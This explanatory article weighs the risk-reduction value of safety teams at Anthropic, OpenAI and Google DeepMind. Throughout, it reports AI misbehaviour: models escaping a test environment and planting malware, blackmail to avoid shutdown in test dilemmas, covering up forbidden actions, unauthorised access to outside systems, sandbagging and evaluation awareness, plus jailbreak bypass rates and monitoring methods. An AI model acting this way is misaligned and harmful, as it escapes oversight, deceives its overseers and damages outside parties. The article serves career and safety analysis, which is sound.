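# Which Safety Team at a Frontier AI Lab Does Most to Reduce Catastrophic Risk

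## What the safety teams do and how to judge what one more person adds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are called frontier labs because they train some of the most capable AI models. Each employs staff to keep its models from doing serious harm. Some study how to train a model to behave well. Others block dangerous requests, pursue fraudsters, measure what harm people could do with a new model, or write rules and talk to governments. For someone who wants to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by working at a lab, the choice among these jobs depends on which dangers each team can affect and how much one more employee would change.

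Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass deaths, harm on a similar scale, or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Most of the labs' work against it concerns two sources, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people do with a model's help, and the usual example is a would-be terrorist who gets instructions for a biological weapon. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, so it can cause harm without a malicious user. A small-scale instance came to light in 2026. OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment, faked identities and planted malware on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody caught them for months, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

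AI could also cause a catastrophe by concentrating power to an unprecedented degree. Ben Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described this worry in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. This danger doesn't fit neatly under either heading, and few of the teams below work on it.

### What each team produces

Alignment researchers try to give models the right aims and behaviour, and to check whether they have succeeded. They produce training methods, tests for hidden misbehaviour and tools for examining a model's internal workings. Anthropic's own overview, *Research*, lists an Alignment team and a separate Interpretability team, which studies how language models work inside. OpenAI describes its Alignment team as researching methods that make AI follow human intent even in adversarial or high-stakes settings, according to *OpenAI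 disbands mission alignment team*, a February 2026 news report on the closure of a differently named group. Google DeepMind's counterpart is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the team's products, including monitors for the AI agents that Google runs internally and "honeypot" tests, which use real deployment situations to see whether a model will commit sabotage.

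Safeguards staff stop users of a released model from getting dangerous help. They build classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests or answers. They also watch for suspicious use, close accounts and train the model to refuse. According to a Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), engineers who do this work must defend Gemini against misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation without blocking beneficial use. They are part of a larger Gemini Safety team.

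Trust and safety is the older industry name for work against abuse of a product, from fraud to threats to life. Google's job advertisement *Engineering Analyst II, Gemini and Labs* covers abuse and fraud across Search, Maps, Gmail and Google Ads, and most of that abuse and fraud could never kill large numbers of people. Trust and safety overlaps with safeguards, because both groups investigate accounts and enforce rules, and the labs divide the work between them differently. Google keeps a Trust & Safety organisation with its own vice president, who co-signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). It also recruits for trust and safety under the DeepMind name, as in *Director, Trust and Safety, Trusted Experiences, DeepMind* (Google DeepMind, 2026). In 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three groups,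 one of which, Safety Systems, took on the safe deployment of models (*OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*, 2023).

Capability testers measure whether a model could do dangerous things, often before release. Their results feed into the lab's safety framework, a written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required protections. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI calls this work Preparedness, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from the job listing that the head of Preparedness develops threat models, runs evaluations and sets risk thresholds. OpenAI denies an August 2026 report that it disbanded the team, and OpenAI (2026) still treats its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. Google DeepMind recruits for the same work through its listing *Research Engineer,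 Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, though Shah and Farquhar note that many teams across Google now share the work.

Policy staff draft the lab's internal rules, study new risks and argue for or against laws. Google DeepMind's *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* (2026), for example, advertised a place on a team that anticipates problems such as persuasion by AI. One team can also do both testing and policy work. Google planned to move its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs handles lobbying, but the team's duties had included tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

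The names shift with each reorganisation. In 2026 they were these:

| Kind of work | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment (also Alignment Science); Interpretability | Alignment | AGI Safety and Alignment Team |
| Safeguards | Safeguards | Safety Systems | Frontier Safety Mitigation, in Gemini Safety |
| Trust and safety | No separate team on its research page | Division replaced in 2023 | Trust and Safety, Trusted Experiences |
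| Capability testing | Frontier Red Team | Preparedness | Frontier Safety Risk Assessment |
| Policy | Policy | Policy teams, with no proper name in the job listing | Responsible Development & Innovation; AI responsibility, now bound for Google's global affairs |

An applicant can learn more about a role from the job description than from the team name, because a change in management can alter the role without altering its title. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's safety teams got a new superior, a vice president for research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

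### Which jobs reduce risk at all

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is the fullest published attempt to sort lab jobs by their effect on catastrophic risk. The organisation published it in June 2023 and revised it substantially in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The article's ratings of individual companies are therefore more than two years old, but its sorting of jobs is less dated because it is based on what each job is for.

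80,000 Hours singles out four kinds of work:

- technical safety research and engineering, including interpretability and threat modelling
- some governance research and advocacy
- the design and running of safety frameworks
- information security, above all the protection of a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) from theft

Each addresses a specific weakness, such as the lack of alignment methods that will still work on much more powerful systems. For that reason, 80,000 Hours thinks a person can reduce risk in these roles even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. The list doesn't name safeguards or trust and safety, although 80,000 Hours wants these roles to address misuse, among other problems.

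Nearly all other jobs at a lab help speed up AI development. The labs are competing to build highly powerful, general AI, so they have reason to hurry. An engineer who makes models stronger speeds this up directly, while a marketer, recruiter or fundraiser does so indirectly by making the company more successful. Faster progress leaves everyone less time to prepare, and 80,000 Hours advises against such jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want the company to win. It makes a small exception for support roles, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the firm. It has also heard of companies that steered applicants for risk-reducing roles towards other jobs during hiring, which is a good reason to settle the exact duties before signing.

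Some of this advice comes from people with ties to the labs. 80,000 Hours refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses both facts. It also warns that governance staff at AI companies have a conflict of interest, because they help shape the rules for their employer and its competitors.

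### The objection that safety work speeds AI up

Safety jobs are harder to separate from other jobs than that sorting suggests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, and it does make models easier to control. But it also turned raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and the money that followed funded more powerful models.

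Strict critics conclude that a safety-minded engineer should refuse every job at a frontier lab. They object to many kinds of safety research. Insight into a model's internals can suggest ways to make it more efficient, and developers can turn a test of dangerous capabilities into a training target. Plans to have AI systems supervise other AI systems require building AI about as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. A lab can also point to a well-regarded safety team when regulators, recruits or the public ask why it is building something so dangerous, even if the team is nowhere near a solution. These critics argue that an individual's good intentions matter little, because commercial pressure decides which safety projects survive and how the company uses them.

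80,000 Hours accepts much of the premise, including that reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably sped up the whole field and that experts disagree sharply about which alignment research has reduced risk on balance. It guesses that much of this research still reduces risk on balance. It also warns that if computing power keeps accumulating during a delay, the last steps to very powerful AI could come faster and leave less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. Todd gave a similar answer in 2026, when the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised the same example. He said that safety research does sometimes improve capabilities, and that the question is whether the benefits outweigh that drawback. He thinks a world with no safety research, where AI advances nearly as fast, would be worse. He also wants other people to build support for a temporary international pause.

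This reply gets some support from Todd's estimate that about a million people work to accelerate AI, while the number working on its largest risks is in the thousands. A safety researcher whose results also advance capabilities therefore adds proportionally much more to safety work than to capabilities work. The reply works well for an ordinary hire, but it works badly for a rare breakthrough such as training with human feedback, a single technique that made the product saleable and attracted far more money than the number of people who invented it would predict.

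The two camps differ mostly in how hopeful they are about alignment. Todd concedes that if alignment cannot work, safety research at a lab does little to offset the acceleration it causes. But if alignment has a fair chance of working and the labs will keep developing AI regardless, staying away gives up that chance.

The objection also applies more strongly to some teams than to others. Shah and Farquhar report that their group used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, and now works closely with the Gemini teams to get alignment methods into the product. That makes the research more likely to matter, but also more likely to help sell the model. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens adds little to a model's abilities, but the lab may be unable to release the model without it. Policy staff do little work on the technology, but they rely on the lab's reputation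 more than anyone. Nobody has measured how much harm comes from lending a lab respectability, and 80,000 Hours' reply largely doesn't address it.

### A yardstick for one more person

Suppose, then, that an applicant thinks some safety jobs are worth doing. A simple product allows a comparison between them:

**Benefit = S × F × M**

S is the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from the source the team addresses, which is misalignment for an alignment team and misuse for a safeguards team. S is the same for every applicant. It can also be ignored when comparing two teams that address the same source, such as the alignment teams at two labs. The shares for misuse and misalignment may add up to less than 100%, because catastrophes can have other causes.

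F is the part of that share that the team's work can reach. A lab's classifiers protect only its own models, so a determined attacker can switch to a competitor's model or to one with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Transfer, the benefit of a team's work to other companies or against other risks, increases F. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 safety framework seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. Work on one risk can also help with another. Shah and Farquhar's interpretability researchers helped build probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, which Google now uses against misuse. If a team can only inform or persuade, F must also account for the chance that somebody acts on its findings.

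M is the proportion by which one more person lowers the reachable part of the risk. People get this factor wrong most often, because they use the team's whole achievement instead. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, think it plausible that nobody else would have done much of their team's work. They were recruiting when they wrote that, and even if they are right, the claim is about the existing team, while the next hire gets the projects that team has not yet reached. Todd makes the general point that returns diminish, because the first few safety-minded people in a company can take the easiest opportunities and leave fewer for those who join later.

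M also depends on who would otherwise get the job, and a strong runner-up lowers it. 80,000 Hours doubts that this effect is large, because an offer is some evidence that the applicant would do better than the next candidate, and because the labs' high pay and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. It makes this argument to people who excuse taking a harmful job by saying that someone else would take it, but the reasoning also applies to useful jobs. An applicant with rare skills for one team and ordinary skills for another will have a very different M in each.

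The three factors resemble the ones 80,000 Hours has long used to judge whole problems: size, solvability and neglectedness. Because the applicant multiplies them, a very low value for any one is enough to rule a team out. A team that faces the larger danger can still be the worse choice if its work addresses little of that danger or if it already has all the people it can use. If a team works against both misuse and misalignment, the applicant calculates the product separately for each and adds the results.

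The formula does not include the harm from acceleration, which has to be subtracted separately. An applicant who partly accepts the objection should estimate that harm for each team, because it varies between teams. An applicant who fully accepts it will find that the harm exceeds the benefit on every team, and should look for work outside the labs.

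## Choosing between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment

In 2025 Dave Orr, who had just left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised for machine-learning experts in a post titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. A commenter replied that most people who could do the job could do something better, such as alignment research. Their exchange contains most of the arguments for and against the two kinds of work, and later evidence bears on several of them.

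### What Safeguards does and why it is hard

Anthropic had recently switched on stricter protections, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, in case the model could give real help to someone seeking a dangerous weapon. The team therefore builds "constitutional classifiers" and probes that check every turn of every conversation with Opus for dangerous content and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. The probes read Claude's internal activity. The classifiers are separate models trained on example conversations that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. (This list is different from Claude's own constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.)

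The hard part is telling a harmful request from a legitimate one. A security engineer checking an employer's server for vulnerabilities and a criminal trying to break into it may type the same words. A biology student and a terrorist might both ask how viruses infect cells. Orr called the boundary "thin and complicated" and thought cyberattacks were an especially bad case. His team tries to combine the request, the answer and signals from the user's account. Too strict a threshold takes a useful tool away from defenders and students, but an attacker can get past one that is too loose by trying repeatedly.

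### The argument against joining

The commenter thought that preventing misuse at Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment does, for these reasons:

- Misuse is the smaller of the two risks.
- Misuse through a lab's own service is much closer to a solution than misalignment is, or at least the solution looks likely to be cheap.
- Safeguards do nothing about weights in other people's hands. The commenter put open-weight models some 6 to 12 months behind the best ones, and expected that thieves would by default steal powerful models.
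- Most misuse through a lab's service involves models from companies other than Anthropic.
- Safeguards at Anthropic probably won't spread to those companies, while Anthropic's alignment research might well improve safety at several.

This is an objection to all three factors in S × F × M. Orr agreed "100%" that alignment is important, but replied that good safeguards at one lab push the others to match them. He said that Anthropic's actions had influenced him while he was at Google DeepMind. Another reader pointed out that the methods could spread if Anthropic kept publishing them, and was told that it planned to.

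A third commenter argued that the main reason to work on safeguards is that the work may help against misalignment, both through its technical methods and through its effect on policy and politics. The commenter thought it reasonable to believe that this benefit could rival that of somewhat thoughtful work on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, especially for someone who deliberately aims for it. Still, the commenter by default recommended Alignment Science to people worried about misalignment, unless they had a strong comparative advantage or a particularly exciting project elsewhere.

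Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks misalignment carries three times as much risk as misuse, and that alignment work can address twice as large a share of its risk as safeguards work can. To reduce overall risk as much in Safeguards as in alignment, that person would have to cut the risk Safeguards can address by six times the percentage they would cut in alignment. A biologist with no machine-learning experience might easily do that. A machine-learning engineer who could do either job probably would not, unless the safeguards work also helped against misalignment.

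There is some evidence that one team can work on both problems. After releasing its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic formed a Safeguards Research Team to monitor for both misuse and misalignment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's words may therefore miss more of both, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers now want monitors, such as probes, that inspect its internal activity. The two tasks still differ, because a misuse classifier defends against a hostile user and its builders can write down what they are looking for. A misalignment monitor may have to catch a model that is itself trying to avoid detection, with few real examples to learn from.

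### How the case against safeguards has aged

There is fairly good evidence that labs can largely stop misuse of their own services. In early 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that classifiers cut the success rate of some 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing, and the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. Four people still got through all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025, so a determined attacker had some chance of success. A redesign in January 2026 reduced the extra computing to about 1%.

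Newer results are similar. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple bypass techniques on Claude models with safeguards, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence, because the researchers work for Anthropic and a skilled attacker would try more than simple techniques. A lab also has a commercial reason to prevent its model from being implicated in bioterrorism, so it would probably pay for much of the work on preventing misuse regardless of who applied. The test results and this commercial incentive both lower the value of one more hire in misuse prevention.

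Jailbreak success rates are less informative about cybersecurity, where the hard part is deciding which requests to block. Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview at all. It was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Trusted defenders got access through Project Glasswing and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

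The point about open weights looks stronger than it did in 2025. Fasano and colleagues published their analysis about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and by then anyone could download a model with similar skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others also take the model seriously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment, and the security firm Irregular recorded successful multistage attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

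So in these tests of cyberattacks, the lag was slightly shorter than the commenter's lowest estimate. The lag for biological weapons could be quite different.

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the release of its weights. This is evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic's warning suggested, but only mild evidence, because a month is short and attackers seldom announce which model they used.

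If an open model catches up within months, a lab's safeguards mostly just delay misuse. How much the delay helps depends on what others do with it. Glasswing's defenders used their head start to find thousands of software flaws, and a company that knows of a flaw can often fix it with an update. Five months helps much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines, protective equipment and controls on DNA orders take longer to put in place. The labs' leaders also expect the worst harm to come from biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 of a serious risk of a major biological attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", as quoted in Axios' *Help wanted*. A safeguards hire who works on biology therefore addresses the graver danger, but the delay they provide will achieve less unless someone else is building defences.

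Safeguards might also lengthen the lag. Orr believes that open-weight developers keep up largely by distillation, training their models on the answers of a better one. If he is right, staff who find and close the accounts collecting those answers would also slow open models. The commenter leaves this out, and it may be the best reason to think that a lab's safeguards have effects beyond its own service.

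GLM-5.3 weakens Orr's point about other labs copying good practice. Zhipu released the model more than a year after Anthropic published its classifier methods, yet simple tricks could still unlock it. Copying seems to work between labs that care about their reputation for safety, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It does little for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifiers out.

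Nobody has evidence that could settle whether misalignment is the larger risk, which is the commenter's starting point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. But since then, Lindsey writes, Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. None of this was a catastrophe, and the case for putting misalignment first is still mostly a forecast about more capable systems. The case also depends on what someone most wants to prevent. Humanity would survive a pandemic that kills millions, but might not get a second chance after a permanent loss of control. People who give great weight to that difference will side with the commenter, while those who mainly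 want to prevent mass deaths in the next few years have a reason not to.

### What alignment training has achieved

The comparison also depends on whether alignment researchers can reduce the risk they work on. The most detailed published case is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that models from across the industry sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. The researchers tried different kinds of further training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had gone through pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, before Anthropic published these scenarios.

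The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then prompted the model that wrote the examples to think openly about its values, and removed the prompt before training. The new examples showed the same behaviour as before but also explained the reasons for it. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

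A very different set of examples, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, did equally well. This "difficult advice" set needed one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader automated assessment. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

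In another experiment, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

The evidence about what carries over to new situations matters more than the low scores. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A lab that trains on its own test can therefore make the test useless as a warning while most of the misbehavior remains. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures,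 and that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

But seven months later, in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result. Before the final stages of a model's training, OpenAI trained one version on documents about aligned AIs and another on documents about misaligned AIs. The two versions scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI used other documents and another model, so this doesn't refute Kutasov and colleagues, who warn that details of Anthropic's own set-up may matter. But it weakens the commenter's hope that alignment work at one lab will readily help the rest.

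Poor generalisation means that the problem is far from solved, which leaves plenty for an applicant to work on. It could also mean that the kind of work a new researcher would do makes little progress on the problem. The gap between 15% and 3% in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment is a reason for some optimism, because it came from a better idea about what to teach, without changing the behaviour shown.

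The lab may no longer need a person for this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them against public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the humans' ideas gave the agents no advantage. Eight hours is not long for research, but a new hire who plans to fix well-measured failures one by one should still expect to add less each year. People are needed for problems where no benchmark can show whether a solution works, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. The same trend affects safeguards work, since resistance to jailbreaks is among the easiest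 things to measure.

On this evidence, the third commenter's default of choosing alignment still seems right for a machine-learning researcher who could do either job well. The leading labs already block most simple attacks on their own services and have their own reasons to continue, and further progress there can achieve only so much while attackers can use open-weight models instead. Alignment has more unsolved problems, though work on them may not succeed. I would widen the commenter's exception for safeguards jobs that involve building monitors to watch AI agents for both hostile users and misconduct by the agents themselves.

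### Everyday abuse and mass harm

Many safeguards jobs are not aimed at preventing catastrophe, although everything so far has assumed they are. In July 2026 Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people who would stop harmful uses of AI. The jobs covered harms ranging from financial scams and cybercrime to chemicals, explosives and nuclear weapons, and paid in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. One was titled "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms", and Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm to attract the right experts.

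The job titles show that the nuclear and biological posts address catastrophic risk and that the fraud posts, which protect people from ruin, do not. The cybercrime and explosives posts fall in between. A cybercrime job might cover both extortion from small businesses and attacks on power grids, and an explosives job might cover both pipe bombs and nerve agents. Applicants for these posts can ask in the interview which cases would take up most of their time.

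Engineering jobs are harder to sort, because the same systems often handle every kind of case. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* is labeled "Trust & Safety" and covers both preventing misuse and protecting users' well-being. In a much narrower Anthropic job, the engineer would measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and test the safeguards against both. The second job is the better choice for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe, unless the first involves building the detection system that the weapons specialists rely on.

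The analyst posts also suit a different group of candidates. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the work isn't coding and calls for real-world expertise in fields such as biology and explosives. Few people with that background could readily join an alignment team instead, so the LessWrong commenter's comparison is mostly irrelevant to them. Their realistic alternatives are government, a university or a biosecurity organisation.

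### Information security as a rival

The commenter's remark about stolen models suggests another job, protecting the weights from theft, that neither side of the exchange recommended. Classifiers run on the lab's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them, on machines where the lab can't close accounts or monitor use. Alignment training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are copied too, but the thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. One theft could therefore undo most of a safeguards team's work on that model.

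Security staff try to prevent theft of a model's weights by limiting who can access them, watching for intruders and dishonest employees, and making it hard to move such large files out unnoticed. The same measures help against misalignment, because a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights elsewhere to escape its developers' control. Theft could also let a rival catch up with the leading lab, leaving the lab without the time it had hoped to spend on safety before releasing something more dangerous.

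Like safeguards, security does nothing about weights that a company chooses to publish. If open models trail closed ones by five months, stealing a model already on sale gains the thief roughly five months. A model that the lab has decided is too dangerous to release, or hasn't finished testing, is more valuable to steal. Labs would guard their weights for commercial reasons anyway, so an extra security hire probably matters most against the intelligence service of a large state, where ordinary commercial security falls short.

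Someone who fears misuse most, and who agrees with the commenter that powerful models will be stolen by default, should therefore consider the security team before Safeguards. But the two teams need different skills. Defending networks and hardware against professional attackers takes years to learn, and a machine-learning engineer who builds excellent classifiers may have no experience with it.

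## Capability testing and policy work, which act through other people's decisions

Capability testers and policy staff produce test results, draft rules and advice, which lower the risk only if someone else acts on them, whereas a safeguards engineer's classifier blocks dangerous requests directly. Holding back a dangerous model removes most of its risk for as long as the decision lasts, so work with even a modest chance of causing that decision may be very valuable. But a test doesn't reduce the risk further if the lab's leaders would have held the model back without it.

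### How a test result becomes a decision

The best-documented example is OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August and September 2026. OpenAI had defined the threat in advance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

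The testers then checked whether Astra could do this. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by human experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

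Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends protections, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Critical, the next level up, requires protections during development too. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It extended its monitoring and paused any internal work with Astra where stricter security controls weren't met. By 1 September it had confirmed the rating and judged the new protections good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

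So a test result did change what the company did, although the release came less than four weeks after the warning. Testing was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the Astra results as reasons for the stricter safeguards. The safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

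A few weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The evaluations tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and reported honestly on its actions.

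This is the strongest evidence that testing can stop a product, but both evaluations measured how the model tends to behave, whereas a Preparedness biologist measures what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction and reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's tendency to cause harm. The GPT-6.1 decision therefore supports alignment testing, which alignment teams also do, more than it supports measuring dangerous capabilities. The August delay is the closer precedent for capability testing.

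Sometimes people outside the company act. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch of its GPT-5.6 models for weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. A tester who can't persuade the lab's leaders may therefore still be able to influence a decision by explaining the result to officials.

### Where the process fails

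AI companies write the capability thresholds they have to follow, and they can change them. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. That may be right, but an alarming test result no longer triggers the pause that a tester who joined in 2025 might have expected. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can make a threshold stricter or looser, so an applicant would need to compare the old and new versions.

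Labs also disagree about how much protection is enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic insisted its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

Capability tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations hadn't caught, found during limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Someone who thinks of an untested failure before the model reaches users adds far more than someone who reruns existing tests, which software can increasingly do.

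A harder problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless when it suspects a test and then behave differently after release.

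A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought, and Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, points out that Anthropic's published safety documentation for the model gives little idea of whether the awareness made it behave better or worse, or by how much. Without an estimate of that effect, nobody can adjust a good score to account for it.

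Test awareness undermines capability testing less than alignment testing, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Astra's working attacks would count as evidence even if Astra suspected it was being tested. A low score is less trustworthy because the model may have held back on purpose, and labs rely on low scores when they decide they can do without extra protections. Researchers who can detect deliberate underperformance would make every other capability test more informative.

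Testing can also do harm. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An engineer who builds secure test environments prevents this kind of accident without having to persuade anyone.

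### The Frontier Red Team's new home at Anthropic

*Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), written by a member of the team, advertised two broad kinds of job. Some recruits would design and run the evaluations that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires, building secure environments and software that gets the best performance out of a model. Others would specialise in biosecurity, cybersecurity or autonomy. They would work out how a model could cause a catastrophe and which abilities it would need, test for those abilities, predict when they might emerge, and build safe demonstrations for experts and other stakeholders. The team was part of both the policy and research sides of the company.

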